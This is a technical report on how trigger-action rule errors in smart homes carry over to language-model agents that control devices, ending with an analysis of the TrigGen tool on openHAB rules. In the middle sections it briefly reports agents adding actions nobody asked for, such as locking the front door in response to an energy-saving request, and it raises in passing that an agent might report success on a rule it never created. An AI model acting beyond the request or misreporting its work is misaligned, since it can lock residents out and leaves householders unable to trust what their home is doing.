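# Checking language-model control of homes against the known errors of trigger-action rules

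## How rules and language-model agents operate a home

In a smart home, software can read sensors and operate devices such as locks, lamps, heaters and blinds. For about a decade, people have usually automated these homes with trigger-action rules, which are stored instructions of the form "if this happens, do that". A rule runs automatically whenever its trigger occurs. People can write these rules without knowing how to program, but they make mistakes. A rule may lack a trigger it needs, or two rules may send one device opposite commands. Researchers have catalogued these mistakes and built tools to find them.

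Householders have recently begun to use language models, programs trained on text that reply to requests in text, to control the same devices. A model becomes an agent when software lets it read the state of the devices and send them commands. The question is how far the tools built to check rules can also check what an agent does.

### Triggers, conditions and actions

Every rule has a trigger and an action, and many also have a condition. Home Assistant's *Understanding automations*, part of the manual for a widely used open-source smart-home platform, explains all three with a rule that turns on the living-room lights when a resident called Paulus arrives home after sunset. The arrival is the trigger, "after sunset" is the condition, and switching on the lights is the action. (Home Assistant and Google both call a rule an "automation", and Google calls the trigger a "starter".)

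A trigger is an event, which happens at an instant, while a condition tests a state, which holds over time. The two sound alike in everyday English. Paulus's arrival is an event, and his being home is a state that lasts from then until he leaves.

The rule engine, the software that runs the rules, waits for events. In Home Assistant, every change in a device's state produces an event. The engine compares each event with the triggers of all the stored rules. When a trigger matches, the engine checks that rule's condition against the state of the home at that moment and, if the condition holds, carries out the action. The action usually changes the state of some device, which produces a new event, so one rule can set off another in a chain.

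Suppose Paulus comes home at five and the sun sets at six. His arrival triggers the rule, but the condition fails because the sun is still up, so the engine does nothing. At six the condition becomes true, but the engine tests it only when someone arrives, so Paulus sits in the dark even though nothing has malfunctioned. To cover this case, the householder has to add sunset as a second trigger, with the condition that Paulus is home.

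A rule can also trigger only after a state has lasted for a set time. Home Assistant's *State changed* gives the example of a reminder sent when the back door has been open for five minutes. The trigger is still an event, the moment the five minutes run out. Restarting the platform before then resets the timer.

### An example home

The examples from here on use a small invented home with six devices. Its platform also records whether anybody is home, which it infers from the residents' phones.

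| Device | States | Commands |
|---|---|---|
| Front-door lock | locked, unlocked | lock, unlock |
| Hall motion sensor | motion, no motion | none |
| Robot vacuum | docked, cleaning | start, return to dock |
| Heater | on, off | switch on, switch off |
| Motorised window | open, closed | open, close |
| Camera on a smart plug | plug on, plug off | switch plug on, switch plug off |

The camera takes no commands and films whenever the plug supplies power. The platform doesn't distinguish this plug from any other. The vacuum and the motion sensor aren't connected in software either, but the vacuum can trigger the sensor when it drives through the hall.

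### From a sentence to device calls

A language model produces only text, so to let it switch on a heater, the platform has to offer it what Home Assistant's *LLM* describes as a set of tools that a model can call. The model writes the name of a tool and the values to use with it, and ordinary software carries the call to the device.

*Leveraging LLMs for Efficient and Personalized Smart Home Automation* (Yu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes how IoTGPT, a research agent for Samsung's SmartThings platform, handles the request "make the bedroom ready for sleep" in three stages.

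In the first, the model classifies the request as a rule, a direct command or a device query, such as asking for the room temperature. The program then fetches the list of devices present, and the model splits the request into subtasks, each tied to one device: adjust the air conditioner, set the humidifier, dim the sleep light. The householder mentioned none of these, so the model supplies them from general knowledge of what people do to bedrooms at night.

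The second stage turns each subtask into commands in the format that SmartThings accepts. The platform's documentation is 9.3 megabytes, so the program looks up only the parts relevant to the subtask. Adjusting the air conditioner becomes three commands (switch on, set the mode, set the temperature), with the mode and temperature left blank. In the third stage, the model fills in the blanks, for example with cooling and 20°C, from a table of preferences drawn from past use. The table has separate entries for contexts such as sleeping and exercising. Where it has no entry, IoTGPT uses a cautious default and flags the choice for the householder.

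Before sending commands to the real devices, IoTGPT tries them on simulated copies and reads the logs. It returns any error message to the model, which revises the faulty part, for up to three to five rounds. This test finds calls that SmartThings would reject, such as one that sets the air conditioner to a mode it lacks, but it doesn't catch valid commands that nobody wanted. One of the 15 people in the user studies complained that an agent had suddenly raised the television's volume to 100, which is a valid setting. In IoTGPT, the householder has to catch such commands in a single review at the end. Yu and colleagues list this as a limitation and propose an automatic cap on the volume, for example at 50.

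After the review IoTGPT sends direct commands at once. Rules go to SmartThings, which stores them and runs them whenever their triggers occur.

Checking is concerned with the three kinds of agent output that change something: direct commands, scheduled actions and rules. In the example home, "Vacuum the hall" calls for a direct command, which the agent carries out immediately and does not store. "Vacuum the hall at three" calls for a scheduled action, which the agent registers now but which runs later, when the home may have changed and a visitor is perhaps asleep on the sofa. "Vacuum the hall whenever everyone has left" calls for a rule, which will keep running for months after the conversation that produced it. The person who asked is usually still paying attention when a mistake in a direct command appears, but a mistake in a rule may have no effect until the first day the circumstances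 are wrong.

IoTGPT has no separate type for scheduled actions. Yu and colleagues give "Turn on the living room lights at 6 p.m." as an example of an explicit request that older voice assistants handle well, but their agent would presumably have to treat it as a rule triggered at that time. If so, the lights would come on every evening until somebody deleted the rule.

Agents can mistake a request for a rule for a direct command. In the second user study, every task called for a rule, for instance "When I watch TV, I want my house to be like a movie theater". SAGE, an earlier agent that Yu and colleagues used for comparison, took such requests for direct commands. It got none of the participants' medium and hard tasks right, while IoTGPT handled them all. An agent that makes this mistake dims the lights once, immediately, and does not dim them the next time the user watches TV. Similar wording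 can belong to either type of request. "Make the bedroom ready for sleep" counts as a direct command in IoTGPT's worked example, whereas "Make the room comfortable for me to sleep at night" appears in the study as a request for a rule.

### What commercial assistants can operate

Products on sale in late 2026 give agents much of this reach. Google's assistant runs on its Gemini models. According to Google's *Get started with Gemini for Home features*, a householder can control devices and create rules by conversation through a feature called Ask Home. Another, Help me create, turns a typed description into a draft rule for the householder to edit and save. In May 2026, according to its release notes, Google added a trigger that fires when a camera sees a scene described in words. Google's suggestions include "Raccoon near trash bin" and "Car door left open". One spoken sentence can also set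 off several actions. *Gemini for Home just fixed one of its strangest limitations* (Oberoi, 2026) reports that since September these can include both music and device commands, such as stopping the music and turning off the lights.

According to a Google help page, the Gemini phone app can operate devices including outlets, thermostats, heaters, fans, curtains, blinds and vacuums. It also responds to indirect requests, so if a user remarks that the sun is too bright in the living room, it closes the blinds. It will not unlock a door. In the example home, it can therefore operate the heater, the vacuum and the smart plug that controls the camera's power. On the same page, Google restricts home controls to convenience and warns against relying on Gemini where someone could be hurt if a device failed to start or stop. Google gives nearly the same warning about rules.

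On 16 September 2026 Google also began letting other companies' agents connect, through early access to Home MCP. The name comes from the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets AI software use other services' tools. Early access covers only subscribers to the top plan in the United States. Any agent that supports the standard, including Anthropic's Claude, can read and control every device in a Google Home and consult its event history, though here too Google blocks the unlocking of doors. *Google Home opens to Claude, OpenClaw and other AI agents* (Constantin, 2026) quotes a warning in Google's developer documentation that a connection "can result in unexpected or even undesired behaviour". By November these outside agents could also create and change rules, according to *Google Home gets more reliable Gemini commands* (Keverenge, 2026). The same round of updates let Gemini ask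 which device a person means when several match.

Home Assistant gives the householder more control over what a model can do. Its original voice assistant, Assist, uses no language model and understands a predetermined list of commands. Home Assistant's *Building the AI-powered local smart home* (2025) describes it alongside the language models that users can now choose instead, some of which run on a computer in the house. Through the built-in interface, a model has the same abilities as Assist on the devices that the householder has exposed to it, and it cannot perform administrative tasks. Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol Client* describes other sets of tools for reading information, controlling devices and managing the system itself, some of which are open only to administrators. Outside apps such as Claude or ChatGPT can also connect, and Home Assistant's *Model Context Protocol*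 describes a connection that exposes only device control.

### Ways of checking, and what counts as an error

A static check examines rules or planned actions before anything runs. A program might list which device each rule operates and what state the rule puts it in, then report any pair where one rule could open the window while the other closes it. There is plenty of time to check a stored rule, but a direct command has to be checked after the model writes the call and before the device receives it.

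Model checking is the most thorough kind of static check. The checker works on a formal model of the home, which lists its possible states and how events and rules lead from one to another. Starting from an initial state, it tries every event that could come next, applies the rules, and records any new states. It repeats this from each new state until it finds no more. Along the way, it checks whether any state breaks a safety property, a statement that must hold at all times. For example, suppose the property is "the window is never open while nobody is home" and a single rule opens the window at eight in the morning. The property breaks if the clock reaches eight and the last resident then leaves, so the checker reports those two events as a counterexample.

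The example home has six devices with two states each, and somebody is either home or not, which makes 2⁷ = 128 combinations. A computer can handle that many easily, but each additional two-state device doubles the number. Yu and colleagues cite an average of 21 connected devices in American households. With only two states each, 21 devices have about two million combinations, before the model includes temperature or the time.

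Simulation runs a plan on virtual devices and follows one course of events at a time, as IoTGPT's dry run does. It can show what the plan would do in the situations tested, but not in others.

A runtime guard is ordinary code, outside the model, that allows or refuses each action after checking the current state of the home. The volume cap that Yu and colleagues propose would be a very simple guard. Because a guard checks the current state, it needs no forecast, but it can still miss violations. If a guard only refuses to open the window while nobody is home, it will let the window open at eight, because the residents are at breakfast. When they leave, the home violates the property that the window is closed while nobody is home, and the guard can't refuse their departure. It would also have to close the window when they leave.

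A confirmation is a request for a person's approval before an action or a rule takes effect. It is the only one of these checks in which the person directly expresses their wishes, and it works only as well as they understand what they are approving.

Each of the other checks needs something written down to compare an action with, because no command is an error in itself. Yu and colleagues tested the agent IoTGPT on 97 requests whose correct commands human annotators had written out beforehand, with the householder's review switched off. Starting with an empty memory, IoTGPT produced all the required commands for up to 83.51 per cent of the requests, depending on the underlying model. It also added commands that were not on the annotators' list for 8.25 to 21.65 per cent of the requests. When asked "If there's no one at home, save energy", it switched off the appliances, as the annotators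 expected, and then locked the door, which was not on their list.

The scoring counted the lock command as excess, although Yu and colleagues concede that some users might think it essential. The command helps a family leaving on holiday, but it locks out someone who has stepped out to the bins with their phone and left their keys inside. The success rate also fell with GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 flash, which are more capable than IoTGPT's default model, GPT-4o. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the newer models adding more such extra commands. That explanation seems inconsistent with their own definition, under which a request succeeds if all the required commands are present, even if there are others. In any case, the figures measure agreement with annotators, who stand in for a householder who could not be asked.

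An action can therefore be wrong because it doesn't match what somebody intended or because it breaks a property that somebody has stated. A machine can check a stated property directly, but it can check an intention only against some record of it, such as the request, a list of past preferences or an answer to a question. An outcome that meets one standard can also fail the other. A window that never opens satisfies the property about the empty house but is useless for ventilation. If a householder explicitly asks the agent to air the hall while everyone is at the shops, the agent must either break the property or refuse the request, and only the householder can decide which of the two to change.

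## Errors people make in household rules, and what an agent changes

Household rules often go wrong when the platform runs them exactly as written but the person who wrote them meant something else. One cause is the difference between an event and a state, which Huang and Cakmak (2015) examined in two user studies in *Supporting mental model accuracy in trigger-action programming*. People interpreted the behaviour of rules inconsistently and made errors when writing rules to produce a desired behaviour.

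In one of their examples, a person wants an email on days when they get to work on time, and writes the trigger "I arrive at work and it is 9am". If the platform treats both halves as events, they have to happen at the same instant. Someone who arrives at 8:50 gets no email, because the two events are ten minutes apart. The person needed a rule that combines an event, arriving at work, with a state, the time being 9am or earlier.

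The same mistake has a different result in Home Assistant, where any single trigger is enough to start a rule, as Anik, Gao and colleagues explain in *Programming of Automation Configuration in Smart Home Systems*. Someone who enters nine o'clock and the arrival as two triggers gets an email at nine every morning, including holidays, and another at every arrival, however late.

Huang and Cakmak also divide actions into instantaneous, extended and sustained ones. Sending an email is instantaneous. Brewing coffee is extended, because it takes some minutes and then stops by itself. Turning on a heater is sustained, because the heater stays on until something switches it off. Most people who write a rule to turn on a heater also want it turned off later.

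The usual wording of rules hides these differences because "if" can introduce either an event or a state. *Language and Temporal Aspects* (2023), a qualitative study of how people read triggers, points out that this makes it unclear exactly when a trigger occurs. In *Improving Mental Models in IoT End-User Development*, Zancanaro, Gallitto and colleagues (2022) tried "when" for events and "while" for states. Participants read eight scenarios, each with a goal and a set of rules, and judged whether the rules would achieve the goal. They understood the rules better with "when" and "while" than with "if".

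*Making trigger-action rules more comprehensible* reports less encouraging results. Its participants tended to prefer "when" for events, but "when" may be no better than "if" at helping people tell an event from a state. The two findings are compatible, since Zancanaro and colleagues tested a fixed format in which each word had its own slot. In ordinary speech, "when" can introduce either an event ("when the door opens") or a state ("when the door is open"), so a spoken request that begins with "when" gives an agent little evidence of which one the speaker means.

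### Ten classes of bug

*How Users Interpret Bugs in Trigger-Action Programming* (Brackenbury, Deora and colleagues, 2019) extended the catalogue to ten classes in three groups: control flow (which rules run, and how often), timing, and mistaken expectations. Shaw's master's thesis, *Visual Trace Debugging of Smart Home Rules* (2024), explains each class.

Three of these errors involve control flow. In an infinite loop, rules trigger one another without end. With contradictory actions, rules undo each other's effects, as when heating and air conditioning alternate and the temperature never settles. In repeated triggering, an action runs many times when the person expected it to run once. Zancanaro and colleagues cite the example of a rule that orders a pizza if its owner comes within a mile of a pizza shop. Being within a mile is a state, so a platform that repeatedly evaluates its rules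 will order another pizza at each check while the owner is in range. An engine that starts rules only on events, such as Home Assistant's, would presumably order one each time the owner enters that range.

The two timing bugs are nondeterministic timing and extended actions. In nondeterministic timing, several triggers occur together and the platform handles them in an unpredictable order. With extended actions, a rule runs again before its previous action has finished. For example, a coffee rule that runs again during brewing makes too much coffee.

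The other five are mistaken expectations:

- Missing reversal: the householder writes a rule that switches the heater on and expects the platform to switch it off again.
- Secure-default bias: the householder assumes that the system falls back to a safe state, for instance that an unlocked front door will relock itself.
- Time-window fallacy: the householder misreads a period of time in a set of rules. They might suppose that "open for ten minutes" adds up all the minutes the window was open, when closing it restarts the count.
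- Priority conflict: several rules operate one device, and the householder can't work out which should prevail.
- Flipped triggers: the householder swaps the event and the state. Swapping the halves of Paulus's rule gives lights that come on at sunset if he is home, which is no use to him when he arrives at ten.

Brackenbury and colleagues tested how well people notice such bugs by showing prewritten rules to 153 people online. Half the rules contained a bug from one of the ten classes. Most classes of bug made it harder for participants to predict correctly what a rule would do. Because participants read rules rather than writing them, the study doesn't show how often people write each kind of bug. Shaw gave 16 people rule sets with inconsistent actions, reversal errors, conditions that could never be true, and loops. Their accuracy, speed and confidence differed significantly from bug to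 bug.

People also struggle to repair rules they know are wrong. In *Helping Users Debug Trigger-Action Programs* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2022), 30 people spent a total of 84 hours debugging rules in a simulated house. The rules were nearly right. One set, for example, was meant to keep a room bright but sometimes opened the shade while people were asleep. Participants often failed to repair the rules without special tools, but did better with software that proposed repairs. Participants either marked what should or shouldn't have happened, or the software inferred this from what they did by hand, such as closing a shade that had just opened.

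Publicly available checkers help little with such faults. Anik and colleagues collected 129 faulty Home Assistant configurations from a user forum and tested them with six validators, programs that check whether a configuration file is valid. The validators detected at most 14 of the faults and repaired none. Most of the faulty files passed as valid, which is informative even though forum posts over-represent the cases that people couldn't solve alone.

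### What eight platforms prevented

*Analysis of the Susceptibility of Smart Home Programming Interfaces* (Palekar, Fernandes and Roesner, 2019) examines whether commercial products prevent such errors. It lists nine classes of error, drawn from earlier studies. Three are already familiar: missing reversals, conflicts (which it calls feature interaction) and chains (feature chaining). Two more come from confusing events with states. A trigger can join two events, like the nine o'clock arrival, or two states, such as "the door is open and the light is on". With two states, it is unclear whether the platform should act once, when both become true, or continuously for as long as both last.

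A householder who wants all the doors locked at night, but writes a rule for only the front and back doors and forgets the basement, has left out an action. As an example of a missing trigger, Palekar and colleagues give the rule "If it is 11pm, turn off the porch light", whose author comes home late to a dark porch because they forgot to add "and I am home". In this report's terms, that rule lacks a condition, so it runs when it shouldn't, which Zhang and colleagues call over-automation. Paulus, sitting in the dark after sunset, has a rule that lacks a trigger, so it fails to run when it should, which Zhang and colleagues call under-automation. Palekar and colleagues' definition of a missing trigger covers both errors, but the first is fixed by adding a condition and the second by adding a trigger.

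The remaining two classes come from *Some Recipes Can Do More Than Spoil Your Appetite*, in which Surbatovich, Aljuraidan and colleagues modelled how information flows through rules on IFTTT, a service that connects devices and online accounts. A secrecy violation passes private information to a wider audience, as when a rule publishes the contents of a private message. An integrity violation lets text or other information from an untrusted source influence a device. This danger extends to everything an agent does, because agents act on text.

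Two researchers independently tried example rules on eight platforms (Amazon Alexa, automate.io, Google Home, IFTTT, Microsoft Flow, SmartRules, Stringify and Zapier), using the versions available on 21 January 2019. They recorded whether the platform allowed the error, lacked the feature that makes it possible, or prevented it.

| Error | Allowed it | Lacked the feature | Prevented it |
|---|---|---|---|
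| Missing reversal | all eight | none | none |
| Conflict | all eight | none | none |
| Chain | the other six | Alexa, Google Home | none |
| Two events joined | none | the other six | SmartRules, Stringify |
| Two states joined | none | the other six | SmartRules, Stringify |
| Missing trigger | Google Home, SmartRules, Stringify | the other five | none |
| Missing action | the other six | Alexa, IFTTT | none |
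| Secrecy violation | all eight | none | none |
| Integrity violation | the other seven | SmartRules | none |

Only two platforms prevented any errors. Stringify showed an error message when someone tried to save a rule that joined two events or two states. SmartRules made such rules impossible to write by offering one form that ran if any of several events happened and another that applied while all of several states were true.

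The middle column makes the products look less prone to error than they are. Palekar and colleagues counted missing triggers as inapplicable to IFTTT because it allowed only one trigger per rule. But a householder could still set IFTTT to turn off the porch light at eleven and come home later to a dark porch, with no way to add the missing trigger. The comparison also treats missing actions as impossible on Alexa, which is hard to explain because it lists Alexa as able to combine several actions in a rule. The ratings for chains depend on which triggers a product offers. Google's rules can now start when a camera sees a described scene, and another rule's action could bring that scene about, so Google Home would probably now be open to that error.

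Palekar and colleagues then sorted the nine classes by what software could do about them. Software can detect and prevent two joined events or two joined states, because these errors show in the form of the rule. It can detect missing reversals, conflicts, chains, and secrecy and integrity violations, but it can't determine whether they are mistakes. For instance, it can detect that a rule sends photos to Facebook, but the householder may want that. It can't detect missing triggers or missing actions without knowing the intention, since a rule that locks two doors is valid in itself.

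For errors that depend on what the user intended, they propose that the platform guess the intention and ask the user about it. The platform could compare a new rule with a large collection of other people's rules. If most people who switch a light on at a set time also switch it off at another, it could suggest adding a rule to switch it off. It could also ask test questions, such as whether the door should be locked at nine. They caution that people tire of prompts.

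### One list, and three ways for an agent to act

The two catalogues overlap, and their 19 entries merge into 13 classes. Coppers and colleagues (2022) carried out a larger merger, reducing 59 types of conflict to 19 categories in a table that Shaw reproduces. That table has no category for a forgotten action or a breach of secrecy, but agents can make both errors.

The second column of the table below gives the names that Brackenbury et al. and Palekar et al. use. The last three columns are inferences from how direct commands, scheduled actions and rules work, not experimental results.

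| Class | Names in the catalogues | Direct command | Scheduled action | Rule written by an agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Event and state confused | flipped triggers, event+event, state+state | Disappears | Changes form: the agent tests a condition now instead of later | Persists |
| Time window misread | time-window fallacy | Disappears | Changes form: the agent miscalculates the time | Persists |
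| Order undetermined | nondeterministic timing | Changes form: the agent sends commands in the wrong order | Persists if two actions share a time | Persists |
| Repeated triggering | repeated triggering | Disappears, unless the agent repeats a call | Disappears, unless the platform stores a daily rule | Persists |
| Action still running | extended action | Persists | Persists | Persists |
| Missing reversal | missing reversal, lack of action reversal | Persists | Persists | Persists |
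| Safe default assumed | secure-default bias | Changes form: the person relies on the agent's caution | Changes form, likewise | Persists |
| Missing trigger or condition | missing trigger | Disappears: the person chooses the moment | Changes form: nobody looks at the home again before the action | Persists |
| Missing action | missing action | Persists | Persists | Persists |
| Conflict | contradictory action, priority conflict, feature interaction | Changes form: a command opposes a stored rule | Changes form, likewise | Persists |
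| Chain | infinite loop, feature chaining | Persists: a command can set off a rule | Persists | Persists |
| Secrecy violation | secrecy violation | Changes form: the agent can pass on anything it reads | Persists | Persists |
| Integrity violation | integrity violation | Persists | Persists | Persists |

Every class of error still appears in the last column, because the rule engine runs a rule the same way whoever wrote it. An agent may make some errors less often and others more often than a person does. A comparison of rules written by people and by models for openHAB, another open-source platform, covers missing triggers.

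Direct commands avoid most errors that depend on a trigger, because the person's request replaces the trigger, but they can still lack a reversal. If somebody asks the agent in the example home to warm the place up, it switches the heater on. The heater then stays on after everyone has left, unless the agent also schedules a command to switch it off or stores a rule that does so when the last resident leaves. Scheduling the heater to come on later is riskier, since the house may be empty by then.

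An agent may well supply the missing half without being asked. It has learned from text what people usually do with heaters, and this knowledge serves roughly the same purpose as the large collection of rules that Palekar and colleagues had in mind. A simple static check could also look for any "on" without an "off". Such a check finds real faults in robot programs that people assemble from graphical blocks. *Common Patterns in Block-Based Robot Programs* (2022) lists missing commands to switch off lights and motors among the most frequent bug patterns, and every instance the researchers inspected by hand had caused a failure. The check would raise more false alarms in a home, because someone who has the door locked at eleven every night may prefer to unlock it themselves in the morning.

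An agent can still confuse events and states when it schedules actions. Suppose a resident says "Start the vacuum at three if nobody's home". The agent could check at noon, find the house empty, and schedule an unconditional start for three, even though someone may be home by then. It should instead store the condition with the command and check it at three, which makes the command a rule that runs once.

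Agents make timing errors too. *SimuHome* (2025), a benchmark that tests agents in a simulated home, includes temporal reasoning among its types of error, such as scheduling something due "in 10 minutes" for the wrong time or miscalculating when the dishwasher will finish. Another type is omitting a step, such as adjusting a fan's speed without first turning the fan on. Agents also scheduled contradictory actions without detecting the conflict. People make arithmetic mistakes too, but a person who types a time into a rule editor sees it on the screen, whereas an agent enters the time in a tool call that the householder may never see.

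Missing actions arise in more ways than forgetting a door. *SMH-Bench* (2026), another test of household agents, describes one that had to set up a reception room for guests with at most ten tool calls. It spent so many of them querying devices that it had changed only part of the lighting when it ran out. In another case the task was a rule to turn on the stair and corridor lights at half brightness when somebody was present. The model inspected possible sensors and never created the rule. These are examples chosen to illustrate kinds of failure, so they give no rate. They do differ from the human error, because a person at a rule editor generally knows whether they pressed "save". (Whether the agent then reports success is a separate problem.)

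An agent should be less likely than a person to leave a door out of a rule, since it can read the list of locks. This advantage may not last once the rule is stored. If the agent turns "lock all the doors at nine" into commands for the three locks that exist today, a fourth lock installed next month will stay unlocked at night. The householder will have no reason to check, because they remember saying "all".

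Neither catalogue has a class for the opposite error, an action that nobody asked for. In a rule editor, the householder chooses each action, so they picked even the unwanted ones. Agents add actions without being asked, as IoTGPT did when it locked the door in response to a request to save energy. A check that looks only for what is missing will not find added actions.

Secrecy violations are harder to trace in an agent than in a rule. A stored rule moves information from its trigger to its action, and anyone can read that path. An agent that answers questions may read the state and history of every device, and any of that can end up in its reply or its next command. For example, it might announce through the hall speaker, with guests present, what time a teenager came in last night. When the agent reads the history, it also sends it to the company that runs the model, unless the model runs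 on a computer in the house. Once an agent has written a rule, the path is visible again, and the flow analysis of Surbatovich and colleagues should apply to that rule much as it does to one written by a person.

### What the householder's sentence adds

Palekar and colleagues considered missing triggers and missing actions undetectable because a rule editor receives only the finished rule. If a householder forgets the basement door and selects only two locks, nothing in the rule shows that a third was intended. An agent starts with the householder's request, so if that was "lock every door at nine" and the plan covers two locks out of three, software can find the omission by comparing the plan with the request and the list of devices. Missing reversals would also become easier to judge, since "heat the bathroom while I'm in the shower" includes when the heat should stop. On this argument,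 some errors would move into a group that is easier to detect.

People's requests often leave out details an agent needs. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) calls a request underspecified when its words and the available context together don't determine one sequence of actions. An agent that goes ahead anyway has to assume what the person meant. In *Trail* (2026), a study of small language models for home control, researchers asked several sizes of Qwen2.5 to "turn off the light" in a home with two lights. The correct response was to report that the request was unclear, but every size turned off the living-room light.

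Requests meant for later leave out even more. In *Remind Me To Check The Stove Before I Leave The House* (2026), people created household reminders in everyday language. Some said only "turn off the stove", with no time or condition, and others used phrases like "around my bedtime". Most rule editors would have required more, because they don't save a rule without a trigger.

*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) argues that people leave out what seems obvious to them, rather than omitting details at random. Whoever wrote the porch-light rule forgot the condition "and I am home", though the editor would have accepted it. They would probably leave it out of a spoken request too, because it seems obvious that a porch light should stay on for someone who is still out. A check that compares the rule with the request would then miss the error, because both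 lack the condition.

Context can make up for some of this. As *Safeguarding LLM Agents* points out, a request that is underspecified in one setting can be complete in another. "Turn off the light" is enough in a home with one lamp, and arguably in a home where only one lamp is on. An agent that can read device states and remember past requests can use both to interpret a command. But people may respond by saying less. *PEC-Home* (2026) is a set of test commands that shrink in four steps, from a full instruction through one without the room to the vaguest, on the assumption that the assistant has learned the household's habits. A language model generated these commands, so they are evidence only of what the designers expect from users. If the designers are right, shorter commands will offset some of the benefit of context.

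The argument and the objection concern different omissions. With a rule editor, something could get lost only when the householder turned a wish into a rule. With an agent, it can get lost when the householder puts the wish into a sentence, or when the agent turns that sentence into an action. Comparing the sentence with the action reveals losses in the second step, such as the stair-light rule that the model never created. This is useful, but many of those errors exist only because an agent now does the translating. If the householder never mentioned a trigger or an action, its absence remains as undetectable as Palekar and colleagues found. The agent can guess what is missing. An earlier assistant called Sasha did this, filling in missing triggers and actions and letting the user criticise the finished plan. *Remind Me To Check The Stove* notes that such guesses can be wrong, and recommends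 follow-up questions instead.

An agent makes it harder to prevent errors that confuse events with states. SmartRules could prevent them because its users had to choose between a form for events and a form for states. In conversation, the agent makes that choice without anyone stating it, and the platform's format ensures that the result has a valid trigger and condition. If the agent swaps the two halves of Paulus's rule, a static check of its form finds nothing wrong. The householder's original sentence may not show which half was meant as the trigger either, if it began with "when". Whether the rule is wrong then depends on what the householder intended.

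Using an agent changes little about conflicts, chains and secrecy violations. A householder who asks for fresh air seldom mentions the rule that closes the window at ten, so the agent can't tell from the request whether they would want that rule overridden, unless they add something like "even if it's past ten".

Even when the user's sentence contains the answer, finding a mismatch between it and the plan is less reliable than spotting two joined events. Ordinary code can confirm that a request beginning with "whenever" led to a stored rule, or that "every door" covers all the locks on the list. But most comparisons need a person or another language model to interpret the words, and either can misread them. If a rule goes wrong months later, the platform can check it against the original request only if it stored the request's wording with the rule.

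## Missing triggers in openHAB rules written by people and by models

A rule with a missing trigger looks complete, so Palekar and colleagues count missing triggers among the errors that software can't detect without knowing the householder's intention. Nandi and Ernst (2016) partly solved this problem for openHAB in *Automatic Trigger Generation for Rule-based Smart Homes*. A rule's action code often shows which events should start it. If the code checks whether the residents are asleep, for example, the rule may need to run whenever that changes. Nandi and Ernst's program, TrigGen, works out triggers from the action code and compares them with the ones the user wrote.

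### How TrigGen works

openHAB represents each device, and each recorded fact about the home, as an item with a current state. The rules that Nandi and Ernst studied have two blocks. The first lists the triggers, any one of which starts the rule. The second holds a short program, the script, which reads and changes items. Conditions have no block of their own, so the author writes them into the script as if-statements.

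TrigGen reads a file of rules and a file of items, and treats each rule in four steps:

1. It parses the script and lists every item the script mentions. If the script mentions a group, such as all the lights on the ground floor, TrigGen lists every member.
2. It removes the items that are not live. An item is live if the script may read its value before writing to it.
3. It takes the remaining items as the triggers the rule needs.
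4. It compares them with the user's triggers and reports any that are missing or unnecessary.

The second step prevents pointless runs. One rule records the day's highest and lowest temperatures by reading the thermometer and writing to two other items. The rule needs the thermometer as a trigger because a new reading can change the result. A change to the recorded maximum doesn't affect the result, because the script overwrites that item without reading it. Nandi and Ernst call a trigger redundant if a run started by it alone never changes an item or a variable. They prove that every item that isn't live is redundant, since nothing the script computes can depend on an old value it never reads. The proof doesn't establish that every live item makes a useful trigger.

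Their main example comes from a real user's home with two items, Away (on when the residents are out) and Sleeping (on when they are asleep in the house). The rule runs when Away changes. If Away is on and Sleeping is not off, the script turns Sleeping off, apparently so that the two are never on together.

Suppose the family leaves for a holiday. Away turns on and the rule runs, but Sleeping is already off. At eleven that night, a bedtime rule turns Sleeping on. Away hasn't changed, so the first rule doesn't run and both items stay on. The script reads both items, so both are live, and TrigGen reports that Sleeping is missing from the triggers. With that trigger added, the rule would run at eleven and turn Sleeping off again.

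The error matters because other rules rely on these items. Nandi and Ernst describe a rule that switches off visitor alerts while Sleeping is on, so that people walking past don't wake anyone. If Sleeping is wrongly on while the family is on holiday, the rule also switches off the alerts, and the family doesn't find out about a stranger at the door.

The table below applies the four steps by hand to five of the rules that Nandi and Ernst print.

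| Rule | Live items | User's trigger | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn Sleeping off when Away is on | Away, Sleeping | Away | Sleeping |
| Turn on the Christmas lamps if Christmas mode is on and the residents are home and awake | Christmas mode, Away, Sleeping | Sleeping turns off | Christmas mode, Away |
| Switch visitor alerts off during sleep | Sleeping | Sleeping | none |
| Record the day's highest and lowest temperatures | Temperature | Temperature | none |
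| Play the chosen radio station | none found | Radio item receives a command | no result |

With the second rule, residents who come home on a December evening find the lamps off, because the rule runs only when somebody wakes up.

### What the 96 rules showed

Nandi and Ernst ran TrigGen on 96 rules published by openHAB users, which took about seven seconds. It produced a correct set of triggers for 91 rules and nothing for the other five. In 77 rules, or 80 per cent, the user had written too few triggers, most often by one. Only 14 of the 91 rules it could analyse had all the triggers it identified as necessary. TrigGen also warned about possible conflicts in 18 rules because another rule changed the same item, and seven of those warnings were false.

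The 80 per cent is better read as the share of rules that fail to react to something their own code depends on than as the share that users would have called wrong. An unknown number of these rules are errors. Nandi and Ernst judged the results by inspection and required a correct set to contain every trigger that isn't redundant, even though a user may not want all of them. Someone might want the Christmas lamps to come on as a greeting when they get up, and at no other time. Their rule already does this, yet TrigGen would report two missing triggers. Nandi and Ernst themselves word the users' intentions as suppositions.

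Forum posts give a lower figure. Of the 129 Home Assistant debugging threads that Anik and colleagues examined, 31 concerned the trigger and 49 the action. The platforms differ, and so do the samples, because people post on forums about faults they have noticed. The fault in the Away rule, for example, could go unnoticed for years until a bedtime rule ran in an empty house. The 49 threads about actions are a bigger problem for TrigGen, because it assumes that the action code is correct.

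The five rules without a result never mention the triggering item in their scripts. The radio rule starts when the radio item receives a command and reads that command from a built-in variable. *Rules DSL*, openHAB's current manual for the language, still recommends that variable for any rule that needs the command, because the rule may start before the item's state has been updated. A search for names in the code would also miss items whose names a script can build as it runs, for instance by adding a number to "My_Lamp_".

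A trigger needs the right kind of event as well as the right item. A rule can start when an item receives a command, receives an update, or changes state, and according to openHAB, an update may leave the state unchanged. A heating rule that starts on every update could run each time the thermometer reports an unchanged temperature.

TrigGen also can't find a missing trigger if the author left the relevant condition out of the script. In the rule "If it is 11pm, turn off the porch light", the script reads no items, so the analysis finds nothing missing. TrigGen can identify the author's arrival as a missing trigger only if the script checks whether they are home. It would probably also miss the trigger in Paulus's rule if the script compares the clock with the time of sunset, because TrigGen generates only triggers based on items. It would find that trigger if the home stored darkness as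 an item.

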